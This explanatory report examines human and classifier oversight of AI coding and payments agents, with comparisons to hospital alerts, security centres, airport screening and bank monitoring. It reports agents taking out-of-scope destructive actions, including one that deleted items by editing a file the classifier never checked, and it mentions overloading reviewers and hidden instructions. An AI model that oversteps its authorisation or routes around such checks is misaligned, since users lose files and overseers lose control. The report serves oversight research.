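A high approval rate alone does not show whether reviewers are paying attention. If one command in 200 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of prompts, which is more than Claude Code's users do. The approval rate depends on how many commands are dangerous as well as on attention, so careful and careless reviewers could have similar rates. Telling them apart requires a seeded test, in which known dangerous commands are deliberately inserted among the prompts.

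The 39% refusal rate for plans is also hard to compare, because users ordinarily revise a plan by refusing it. The option reads "No, keep planning" and lets them tell Claude what to change. Many of these refusals may be matters of taste, but the rate does show that people engage when a request is about something they have a view on. Unlike many commands, a plan describes the work the way the user thinks about it.

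*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of reports about agents that mishandled files, supports this reading. User review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involve both). The prompts showed commands but not their effects on the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Even an attentive user may not have enough information to judge the request.

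The settings users choose are better evidence that they want fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic gives 5% for rules that allow any shell command and another 43% for rules that approve an interpreter such as Python, but doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or of those with rules. Approving an interpreter is nearly the same as allowing any command, because a Python script can delete files or send data anywhere. At some point, 62% of users had bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

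A company that relied on Manual mode as a control often lacked that control in practice. Its written policy might require a person to approve every command, while a rule in a developer's settings file approved most of them in advance. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules while it is running, so they no longer bypass review, but the classifier then makes the decision instead of a person.

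People who stop approving each step may still be supervising the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, cites earlier usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. They watch the work and step in when it goes wrong. That may suit edits that a developer can undo, but it comes too late to stop a payment.

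### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for severity, where 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. The model also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action, to separate unintended harm from requested harm. At severity 7 or above, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Manually approved sessions had the higher rate at every level of severity.

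This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because nobody assigned users to a mode. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes production changes by hand. Users who follow that advice move their most dangerous work into the manual group, which would contain more serious accidents even if its reviewers were excellent. The flagged sessions are also not a random sample. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the percentage there would fall without any gain in safety. A fair comparison would need the same kinds of task in both groups and the number of accidents per session across all sessions.

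### Ambiguous instructions

The commands in the experiment were clearly dangerous, but many harmful mistakes look ordinary, as when an agent asked to "clean up old branches" deletes a colleague's work. Anthropic reported in the spring that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness in April with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. The agent had to delete old branches, cancel jobs, restart services or remove stored files, and each request came with a fixed list of the items the agent was allowed to touch. Forbidden items, such as another user's job with a similar name, closely resembled the allowed ones. Across all sessions, the agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, of which 142 were unsafe. Auto mode let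 115 of the unsafe actions through, a miss rate of 81%.

In 51 of these misses, the action never reached the classifier because the agent edited a file inside the project folder. For example, when the agent could not find the usual tool for deleting stored items, it removed them from the file that listed them, which had the same effect. The classifier checked the other 64 actions and allowed them. Of all the actions it checked, it missed 70% of the unsafe ones and blocked 32% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues stress that their miss rate is not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they built their test around the boundary of what the user had authorised. They used a Claude model to label the actions, though a human checker agreed with 44 of the 50 labels checked.

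Anthropic tightened auto mode over the following months. According to its changelog, auto mode began in June to block commands that discard uncommitted work unless the user asked for that, and Anthropic added an optional setting that sends all shell commands to the classifier. In July, auto mode began prompting the user before certain deletions whose target it could not determine, and a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, became the default classifier. The exemption for edits inside the project folder largely remains, so a company that keeps live operational data there still has the gap.

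Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same 128 tasks on a version of Claude Code from the autumn. The classifier missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%) and blocked 19 of 52 authorised ones (37%). The earlier rates, for actions that the classifier examined, were 70% and 32%. The miss rate appears to have improved modestly, but the agent had also changed and the samples are small. When the researchers resubmitted the same 24 actions, the classifier missed 10 on one occasion and 16 on another.

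Yang and colleagues tested agents from three products and found that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions they proposed broke rules that neither the user's request nor any earlier output had stated. For example, a user had asked an agent to delete old files but had not added "only mine". When the researchers added a sentence to each request naming the permitted owner, environment and component, the Claude Code classifier's miss rate on the same recorded actions fell from 67% to 8%, and its rate of wrongful blocks fell from 42% to 2%. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the extra sentence, none of them proposed an out-of-scope action.

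A stronger model left the number of misses about the same or slightly higher in two of the products. In Claude Code, misses fell, but only because the stronger model refused to answer and the software treats a refusal as a block.

The classifier's restricted view also mattered, but only once the rules were explicit. In a common test procedure with ten model settings, checkers that knew the rules missed 60% of forbidden job cancellations when they could not see the results of earlier commands, and 4% when they could. Anthropic withholds these results from its classifier to keep hidden instructions away from it, so the company has to weigh the risk of such instructions against the risk of missed violations.

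Neither study included human reviewers, so neither gives a human catch rate to compare with these figures. Unlike the classifier or a second human from another team, the developer who made the request knows which jobs are theirs. The added sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct. Companies would have to write such limits themselves and keep them up to date, and Yang and colleagues did not test incomplete or incorrect ones.

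### Production changes still go to a person

Anthropic argues that its classifier beats the typical user, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The documentation also warns against using auto mode "as a replacement for review on sensitive operations". This advice is compatible with Anthropic's argument because people can give proper attention to each of a handful of production changes.

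Some customers already divide the work this way. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, describes a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto who uses auto mode for most tasks but checks each call by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, reviews anything that Claude is about to send to another team. A manager at Garner Health has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. These are success stories on the vendor's site, so they are weak evidence of how common the practice is, but they show that some engineers, without a regulator requiring it, sort actions into risk tiers by possible harm.

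In each case, though, the reviewer is the person running the agent, so a two-person rule would still require someone else.

### A model of a reviewer who tires

If attention runs down, the choice of which actions to send to a person affects how well that person reviews all of them. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, works this out in a simulation. A guard, which is software that scores each action for risk, lets low-scoring actions run and escalates the rest to one human reviewer. The reviewer's reliability, meaning the chance of stopping a dangerous action, is

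r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where ℓ is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. Up to C the reviewer never errs. Beyond it, every further review takes two percentage points off, until reliability reaches a floor of 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 is perfect for the first 25 actions, stops 60% of dangerous ones at the 45th, and is down to 20% from the 65th onwards.

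Dangerous actions can get through if the guard escalates too few actions and lets them run without review, or if it escalates so many that routine ones use up the reviewer's attention before the dangerous ones arrive. Turan ran the model on 125 agent actions, chosen to be hard to judge, and varied how many the guard escalated.

| Capacity | Safest share to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when the guard escalates everything |
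|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, the safest policy sends 80 of the 125 actions to the reviewer. According to the formula, the reviewer's average chance of missing a dangerous action is about 36% over a queue of 80 and about 52% over a queue of 125. (Turan's own result for full escalation is 57%, presumably because more of the dangerous actions came late in the queue.) The longer queue lets the reviewer catch some dangerous actions that the guard would have approved, but the extra reviews cause more misses than they prevent.

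The harm from extra reviews depends largely on the order of the queue. In this model, an extra review never affects earlier ones, so if the reviewer could take the riskiest actions first, escalating the rest afterwards would do no harm. Per-action approval prevents that ordering because the agent waits for an answer to each step before it takes the next.

Turan assumed the slope, floor and capacity in the fatigue model instead of fitting them to data from real people, and the result that full escalation is worse follows from those assumptions. One author labelled all 125 actions. The model also assumes that fresh reviewers make no mistakes, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands from the start. The model is useful because it makes the trade-off explicit, and a company could replace the assumed curve with one from its own seeded tests. Someone who wants a bad action approved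 can also overload reviewers on purpose.

Turan limits the argument to judgements that have no agreed right answer. Where the truth eventually comes out, as with bank fraud, he recommends measuring the human and the software against it and using whichever predicts better. Payments may therefore be easier to handle than shell commands, at least in firms that record which approvals turned out to be wrong.

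### Oversight that wears down the overseer

Turan's reviewer would presumably recover overnight, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents also does lasting damage, that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who let an agent do the work get less practice at it, so they lose the skill they need to recognise a bad action. The idea goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that automation leaves operators least prepared for the rare moments when it fails.

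Per-action approval could also create a feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals as a sign that an agent did well. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training on those approvals could produce agents that write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make careless approval more likely. This could happen without anyone intending it, wherever a company rewards approval itself.

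Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for both developers and the organisations that use agents. Developers can add friction at important moments, such as by having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or by asking what assumption an approval rests on. They can also group related actions so that a person judges them together, and let software check whatever needs no judgement. Employers can enforce breaks, rotate staff between tasks, and have people regularly do the work without AI. They can also run seeded tests, called canaries, and give a reviewer who fails one a break or retraining. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers might turn it into a performance target.

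The paper also answers the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Unlike a search engine, which returns a page for the user to judge, an agent asks the user to authorise an action in the middle of an unfinished plan. Mitchell and colleagues argue that better explanations will not solve the problem, because explanations require the attention that users are running out of, and can increase misplaced trust. They also argue that better-aligned models will not make oversight unnecessary, since laws require it now and the models are not reliable enough yet.

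The evidence for short-term fatigue is strong and consistent with older research on hospital and security alerts. The claim of lasting decline is less certain for agent approval, because much of the evidence comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays. Mitchell and colleagues also do not test their remedies on people who approve agent actions. Anthropic's experiment suggests that most of the possible gain from these remedies would come from asking fewer questions and making each one intelligible. If breaks and rotation had kept every tester at the early catch rate of 17%, the group would have caught about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143, and would still have missed more than 870.

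Another of their remedies is to separate roles, so that the person who oversees an agent does not benefit when its output gets approved. Claude Code instead sends its prompts to the developer who wants the task finished. A two-person rule would add a reviewer who has less reason to hurry but also knows less about what the developer meant to allow. That reviewer could not judge an action like deleting "old" files unless the developer had first written down whose files they were.

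## Alerts in hospitals and security centres: how people handle long queues of warnings

Anthropic tested people who answered permission prompts for a single coding session. Hospitals have decades of records of doctors clicking through drug warnings every working day, which researchers can compare with patients' charts. Computer security teams, airport screeners and bank investigators also work through long queues that contain few real dangers. Airports and banks have developed ways to measure what their staff let through.

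### Prescribing alerts and overrides

When a doctor orders a drug on a hospital computer, software checks the order against the patient's record. If the drug interacts with one the patient already takes, or the record lists an allergy to it, the software shows a warning called a prescribing alert. The doctor can then change the order or override the alert by going ahead anyway. Some systems ask for a reason for the override, and doctors often choose "will monitor".

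Clinicians have long tended to override drug safety alerts. van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*, reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts. Two newer reviews cover only alerts about interactions between drugs. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 articles and found an average override rate of 90%. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, included 44 studies and found an average of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. Because rates vary so widely, neither average is a good guide to the rate at a particular hospital.

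In two Saudi hospitals, software produced 4.4 million alerts for 5.1 million prescribed medicines, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*. Clinicians overrode 95% of the alerts and left no reason for 37.7%.

These figures do not predict how people will treat an AI agent's requests, because the roles are reversed. The doctor is the maker and the software is the checker, whereas in per-action approval the software is the maker and a person is the checker. A doctor who overrides an alert is therefore a maker dismissing the checker's objection. The doctor often has information that the software lacks, such as that the patient has taken both drugs for years, but someone approving an agent's command usually has less information than the agent about the work so far. An alert also gives the doctor a specific reason for suspicion,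 while a permission prompt appears whether or not anything is wrong. The closest match to an override in agent work is a developer allowing an action that a classifier has blocked.

The hospital research is still useful for the narrower purpose of showing how people's responses change when prompts become more frequent, more repetitive or easier to dismiss.

### Justified and careless overrides

An override rate, like an approval rate, does not distinguish good judgement from carelessness. Researchers can tell them apart through chart review, in which clinicians read the patient's record and judge whether the override was appropriate.

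Karen Nanji, an anaesthetist at Massachusetts General Hospital, and her colleagues examined 157,483 alerts. Clinicians overrode 82,889 of them, and the researchers judged about half of those overrides appropriate, according to the trade publication HealthExec. A later three-year review at a 793-bed teaching hospital found that clinicians overrode alerts for inpatients at a higher rate, but that a higher proportion of the overrides were appropriate. Both rates were higher still in six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston.

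| Setting | Share of alerts overridden | Share of reviewed overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Outpatients | 53% | about 50% |
| Hospital inpatients | 73% | about 60% |
| Intensive care | 88.5% | 82% |

The unit with the most overrides had the smallest share of bad ones, which is a reason not to rank reviewers by how often they approve. The comparison is loose, because the reviewers in intensive care judged only selected types of alert. Even clinicians with high override rates are often right to override. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports that 68.2% of a sample of 496 overrides were appropriate, all of them by the 62 primary-care providers with the highest override rates.

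Chart reviews also allow a rough estimate of the catch rate, the share of warranted alerts that clinicians heeded. Of every 100 inpatient alerts, clinicians accepted about 27 and overrode 73, and about 29 of those overrides were inappropriate. If all 27 accepted alerts were warranted, clinicians heeded 27 of 56 warranted alerts, or 48%. The same calculation for outpatients gives 64%. Both figures are upper limits, since clinicians must have accepted some needless alerts too. They are well above the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, but the clinicians saw an explicit warning and the testers did not.

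Inappropriate overrides do harm patients. In the intensive care units, possible or definite injuries from the drug followed 16.5% of inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7% of appropriate ones. Most of these injuries were only possibly due to the drug. Still, the difference suggests that the overrides the reviewers judged inappropriate were in fact riskier.

The averages hide large differences between types of alert. At the 793-bed hospital, reviewers agreed with 98% of the overrides of duplicate-drug alerts, but with only 2.2% of the overrides of alerts suggesting a different drug because of the patient's kidney function. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, argue that such differences are evidence against fatigue being the whole explanation. A clinician who has stopped reading alerts would dismiss all types at about the same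 rate. One who wrongly dismisses a particular type may have misjudged its importance, or the alert's explanation of the danger may be poor. Fewer alerts would help a clinician who has stopped reading them, but one who misjudges a particular type needs a clearer warning.

Ray and colleagues examined 22 systematic reviews. Only one defined alert fatigue in a measurable way, and only three reported how many overrides were inappropriate. They recommend measuring fatigue as a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. The decline in Anthropic's seeded test comes closer to that measure than most of the hospital literature does, although the test covers only one session.

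Some hospitals have a second person review overridden alerts. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes a large teaching hospital where prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts in the "very severe" category, and pharmacists then reviewed overrides. The pharmacists recommended a change in 3.2% of the cases they reviewed, and prescribers accepted 79.2% of those recommendations, so about one review in 40 led to an accepted change. Whether that justifies the pharmacists' time depends on how much harm the changes prevented. Revising the alert for a single combination of blood thinners would have been an easier improvement, since that combination caused half of all the alerts.

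Evidence that alerts protect patients is limited. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, found only eight suitable studies, with 43,413 patients in total. Alerts roughly doubled the odds that clinicians changed their prescribing, but harmful interactions did not fall significantly. The estimate is compatible with anything from a 44% reduction in the odds of harm to a 34% increase.

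### Repeated alerts and workload

People use "alert fatigue" for at least two processes. One is overload, in which a clinician receives too much information to pick out what matters. The other is desensitisation, in which the same alert loses its effect as it becomes familiar. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested for both in three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. The clinicians received about 326,000 drug alerts and 1.27 million reminders, such as a prompt to offer a flu vaccine.

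Acceptance of reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder per patient visit. If that held over a longer range, a clinician who received three more reminders per visit than a colleague would accept them at about a third of the colleague's rate. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders.

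Repeats made up about a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts. If clinicians had overridden a drug alert the first time, they overrode repeats of it for the same patient 99.9% of the time. That may be reasonable, since a doctor who has decided that a patient can safely take two drugs together learns nothing from a second warning about them.

Ancker and colleagues found no sign of desensitisation. Of the six new reminders they followed, acceptance fell after an early peak for only one, a flu vaccine reminder that probably became less relevant as the season went on. A more recent paper, *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, covers an alert that appears only if the patient's genes affect how the body breaks down certain painkillers. Clinicians accepted 60% of these alerts in both 2020 and 2024. But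 six reminders are a small sample, and Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which responses to alerts about a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

The evidence on workload is limited because Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians with one another, so those who received more reminders may have differed in other ways, such as having sicker patients. The number of patients seen in a year is also a crude measure of time pressure on a given day, and nobody checked whether the overrides were appropriate. Still, the results suggest that giving an agent's reviewers fewer tasks may help less than cutting the number of prompts in each task.

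The obvious first step is to remove repeated requests. If a person has approved a command for one target, the agent need not ask again that day to run the same command on the same target. This exemption is much narrower than the allow-rules that many Claude Code users wrote.

### Severity tiers

Hospitals can sort alerts by severity, so that the most serious ones look different and are harder to dismiss. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic medical centres that used the same service to detect drug interactions, but only one displayed the alerts in tiers. Across 71,350 alerts, clinicians complied with 29% at the site with tiers and 10% at the site without.

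Clinicians complied with 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital that tiered its alerts, and with 34% at the hospital that did not. The 100% figure is weak evidence of attention, because the tiered site used hard stops, which prevent a doctor from ordering the drug combination at all. Moderately severe alerts are a better test, and clinicians complied with 29% of those at the tiered site and 10% at the other. The two hospitals may have differed in other ways.

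Until May 2015, the outpatient software at Brigham and Women's Hospital sorted dangerous drug combinations into three tiers. It blocked the most dangerous combinations, interrupted the doctor and required a reason to proceed for the middle tier, and showed a line of text that needed no response for the lowest tier. The hospital then moved to a commercial system that interrupted the doctor for all three tiers and distinguished them only by colour, icon and label. *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Wright, Aaron and colleagues, 2018) compared the six months before and after the move. Interrupting alerts rose from about 2 to 11 per 100 orders. Acceptance fell from 100% to 8.4% for the most severe alerts and from 29.3% to 7.5% for the middle tier.

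Wright and colleagues found that acceptance also fell for the same pairs of drugs, so the decline was not only due to the new system's many warnings about trivial interactions. Doctors had accepted 29.6% of the alerts about citalopram (an antidepressant) with omeprazole (a stomach medicine), but accepted 8.9% under the new system.

In March 2016 the hospital stopped showing the lowest tier of interaction alerts unless a doctor asked for them, which halved the number shown. Acceptance of the most severe alerts rose only from 9.1% to 12.7%, and of the middle tier from 6.9% to 9.2%. The number of alerts was therefore a small part of the problem, unless months of excessive alerts had already made doctors distrust the system, a possibility that Wright and colleagues leave open.

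They thought the way the software presented the alerts mattered more. The old system had warned doctors as soon as they selected a drug. The new one waited until they signed the orders, when the work was done, and then showed all the warnings in one batch that they could dismiss with a single click. An agent that presents a finished plan with one "approve all" button has the same weaknesses.

In more recent figures, the outcome depends strongly on how hard it is to proceed past a warning. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) reports results from a specialist hospital whose software checks prescriptions at three levels.

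| Level | Alerts | Prescriptions intercepted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 3,321 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 37,039 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 517 | 1.0% |

Reminders made up 42% of the alerts but only 1.3% of the interceptions. The hospital could drop nearly all of them with little loss, provided that none of those 517 interceptions prevented a serious injury. The high share at the mandatory level is due in large part to the hospital's decision about what doctors may do, so it is weak evidence of how carefully they read the alerts.

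The best evidence that fewer alerts can make care safer comes from a randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive care units. Researchers limited the alerts to drug interactions that were dangerous in intensive care, introducing the change to the units in random order. Afterwards, doctors gave 12% fewer high-risk drug combinations. Four of the units had previously used no interaction alerts, so the 12% combines the effect of better alerts with the effect of having any. The reduction is modest, but the trial measured the drugs patients received, not just how doctors responded to alerts.

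### Alert triage in security centres

A security operations centre is the team that watches an organisation's computers for signs of attack. Its tools raise an alert when they detect something suspicious, such as a login from an unusual country. Analysts then triage the alert, deciding whether to dismiss it, investigate it or pass it to a more senior colleague. Analysts resemble people who approve an agent's actions more closely than prescribing doctors do, because analysts judge activity they did not start. However, an agent stops if nobody answers its approval request, whereas the activity behind an alert has usually already happened, and an intruder can carry on if nobody opens the alert.

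Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 about the quality of these alerts. The practitioners confirmed that false positives were very common, although the study collected perceptions and did not count alerts. Most of what they called false positives were alerts that Alahmadi and colleagues call benign triggers, where the tool correctly detected the behaviour it was designed to detect, but the behaviour had an innocent explanation, such as an administrator running a scan. A more accurate detector would not remove such alerts. The tool would need information about what the organisation's staff were supposed to be doing, which Claude Code's classifier also lacked when users did not state their limits.

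Recent research has better data on the number of alerts and the time each one takes than on how many go unexamined. *SherAgent* (2026) describes a security centre that received thousands of raw alerts a day in December 2025. In a sample of 596, more than half were of a kind that had not occurred before, so the analysts had no earlier case to guide them. An analyst needed 10 to 20 minutes to triage and investigate one high-severity alert. At 15 minutes each, 300 such alerts a day would take 75 hours, which is more than nine analysts could work in eight-hour shifts. A centre without enough analysts has to leave some alerts unopened or spend less time on each.

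The percentages of ignored alerts quoted in the trade press mostly come from surveys that ask managers for an estimate, often on behalf of companies that sell alert-handling software. These surveys show that managers feel overwhelmed, but they are a poor measure of how many alerts are ignored. Some individual failures are well documented. In 2013, according to a column in SC Media, a security trade publication, the retailer Target's tools detected malware that was stealing customers' card data, but analysts who were used to false positives overlooked the alerts.

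Counting unopened alerts would not be enough anyway, because what matters is how many of them were real attacks. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), a paper on AI systems that triage alerts, sets out three measures that belong together:

- the miss rate, which is the share of real attacks that the system dismisses;
- the investigation load, which is the share of alerts that it sends to an analyst;
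- the negative predictive value, which is the share of dismissed alerts that were in fact harmless.

Any one of these measures can mislead on its own. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 alerts are real attacks. A system that dismisses every alert has an investigation load of zero and a negative predictive value (the share of dismissals that are correct) of 99.9%. Its vendor could truthfully advertise the 99.9% figure even though the system misses every attack.

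Written explanations are not a reliable substitute for measuring what reviewers miss. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) found that analysts in a real security centre were often right about which alerts were real threats, but struggled to give accurate reasons based on the evidence. A company that makes reviewers explain each approval may therefore collect poor explanations for sound decisions. It may also collect stock phrases, as hospitals do with "will monitor".

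### Rare faults are easier to miss

The base rate is the share of all items in a queue that are in fact faulty. A low base rate causes two separate problems, the first of which is simple arithmetic. Suppose that a detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags only 1% of harmless events. If p is the base rate, c the catch rate and f the rate of false alarms, the share of flagged events that are real attacks is

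pc ÷ (pc + (1 − p)f).

If one event in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector classifies both attacks and harmless events correctly 99% of the time, just under 1% of its alerts point to real attacks. The real proportions can be more extreme. Between 2018 and 2022, the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois logged 115 million network alerts and recorded 11 successful attacks. That is about ten million alerts for every successful attack, although one attack can set off many alerts.

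The second problem is psychological. In 2005, the vision scientist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues reported in *Nature* that people miss more targets when targets are rare, even if the targets are no harder to see. Their volunteers looked for tools among overlapping objects in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage.

| Share of pictures that contained a tool | Share of tools missed |
|---|---|
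| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

In the base-rate effect, people searching cluttered pictures stop looking sooner after a long run of empty ones. They also come to need stronger evidence before reporting a target. Both habits save time and are usually harmless, because nearly all the pictures contain no target.

The psychologists Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff objected in 2007 that many of these misses were slips of the finger by people who had grown used to pressing "no". When their volunteers could correct their last answer, the effect largely disappeared. Wolfe's group replied two years later with a study using more realistic luggage pictures, in which people still missed many rare targets even though they could correct themselves. With approval prompts, a short delay before the action runs would help a reviewer who clicks "yes" by habit and notices the danger a second later,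 but not one who has stopped looking.

The percentages do not transfer to reading commands, which is a different task from searching a picture. The effect does suggest that reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors as agents become more reliable. Suppose an agent's error rate falls from one action in 100 to one in 1,000, and its reviewers' miss rate rises from 30% to 50%. They would miss 50 errors in 100,000 actions instead of 300, so the better agent would still be much safer. But the company would be wrong to assume that its reviewers still catch the same share of errors as when it last tested them.

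### Planted threats in airport screening

Real threats are especially rare at airports, where a screener may work for years without seeing a bomb. Airports address this with threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or explosive device into the X-ray image of a passenger's real bag. If the screener spots it and presses a button, a message says the threat was fictional, and the software removes it from the image so the screener can check the real bag. If the screener lets the bag pass, a message reports the miss.

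This is a seeded test that runs all the time. It raises the number of threats that screeners see, which should counter the base-rate effect. If a screener views 150 bags an hour and the software puts a threat in one bag in 50, the screener sees three threats an hour instead of perhaps none in a career. Wolfe's group found support for this in the laboratory in 2007, when short bursts of frequent targets with immediate feedback helped people keep finding rare ones afterwards. The test also lets the airport measure each screener's catch rate, which it can't do with real threats because they are far too rare.

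That catch rate covers only the kinds of threat in the software's library. Screeners may learn to recognise pictures that come up repeatedly, or notice that an inserted object looks slightly wrong against the bag. The inserted gun also isn't hidden the way a smuggler would hide a real one. A score of 90% therefore means the screener finds 90% of threats like those in the library, and the library needs regular additions.

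A company could test the people who approve an agent's actions in the same way, much as Anthropic did in its experiment. For the payments agent described earlier, with 80 payments and changes of bank details a day, one planted item in 50 would mean about eight a week. The planted items would have to resemble real fraud, such as an invoice from a known supplier with one digit of the account number changed. If they were cruder, reviewers would learn to look for the crude ones.

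The feedback has to reach the reviewer straight away. A monthly report of misses would measure performance but do little to keep reviewers alert. The company also has to remove planted items from its payment records. Two approvers on the same item should answer separately, or the test will measure only the more careful one.

### Samples from below the threshold at banks

Seeded tests measure how well people review a queue, but they don't cover items that never enter it. Banks face this gap when they monitor for money laundering. Most countries require banks to watch for suspicious transactions and report them to the authorities. The banks' software flags transactions that match certain patterns or scores them for risk. Investigators examine those above a threshold, and nobody examines most of the rest.

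Banks justify the threshold with below-the-line testing. The bank draws a random sample of transactions that fell just short of the threshold and gives them to investigators, who examine them as ordinary alerts. The bank then counts how many deserved a report. Ideally the investigators do not know which cases come from the sample, since they might otherwise expect to find nothing and look less carefully.

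Suppose 10,000 transactions a month fall just below the threshold, and investigators examine 500 of them. If five deserve a report, the bank is probably missing about 100 reportable transactions a month in that band. It can compare that 1% rate with the rate above the threshold to decide whether to lower the threshold. If none of the 500 deserves a report, the bank has evidence for leaving the threshold alone, although the sample only sets a plausible upper limit on the true rate.

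Regulators expect this sort of evidence. Since 2017, New York's financial regulator has required the banks it supervises to test their monitoring programmes and keep reassessing their thresholds. A bank can leave most transactions without human review if it can show why it chose those thresholds. Hospitals rarely have comparable evidence for switching off a tier of alerts. They tend to rely on expert panels and override rates, and a high override rate may only mean that doctors were ignoring good warnings.

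Below-the-line testing also has weaknesses. Investigators decide what counts as suspicious but seldom learn whether a customer was really laundering money, so the test cannot detect patterns they do not recognise. They also learn little about transactions far below the threshold from a sample taken just below it. Criminals exploit this by splitting large sums into small payments that attract no attention. A bank can guard against that by adding a sparser random sample from the whole range.

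The same method suits the 3,920 actions a day that the payments agent takes without approval. A reviewer could compare a random 40 of them each day with the original invoices and supplier records, which would take half an hour at 45 seconds each. If the reviewer found that the agent had copied one account number in 100 wrongly, the company would know that its lowest risk tier was unsafe, even if the two approvers had confirmed every payment. An attacker using hidden instructions would target actions that nobody reviews, so the sample has to include the kinds that look harmless. The reviewer would usually find an error only after the agent had made it, which is acceptable for a ledger entry that staff can correct but not for a payment that has left the account.

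## Medication double checks and a Citibank payment: what a second checker adds

Airports and banks measure what individual reviewers miss. Under a two-person rule, the second reviewer helps catch mistakes only by noticing faults that the first overlooked. Hospitals offer the most direct evidence on how often that happens, because many require two nurses to check certain drugs, and researchers have observed those nurses on the wards and counted errors. Two incidents at Citibank show how a very large payment can get past everyone assigned to check it.

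### Independent and primed checks

Before giving a drug, a nurse checks that the patient, drug, dose, time and route are correct. For dangerous drugs, and often for children, hospitals require a second nurse to check the same things.

In an independent double check, the second nurse starts from the prescription and works out the answer without knowing what the first nurse concluded. The two then compare results. In a primed check, the first nurse tells the second what to expect, and the second confirms it.

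Suppose a doctor prescribes 0.5 milligrams of morphine and the first nurse misreads this as 5. In a primed check, the nurse holds up the syringe and asks a colleague to confirm 5 milligrams. The syringe contains 5 milligrams, so the colleague agrees, and the patient gets ten times the intended dose. In an independent check, the colleague reads the prescription, gets 0.5 milligrams, and the two answers don't match.

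Someone who approves an AI agent's action is nearly always doing a primed check, because the request opens with the proposed action.

### Evidence from hospital wards

In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019) reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence that double checks reduce errors or harm compared with single checks. They rated only three studies as good. One of these linked double checks to fewer errors, another found no significant effect, and the third measured only whether nurses followed the rule. None of the 13 measured harm to patients, and only three reported whether the checks were independent or primed.

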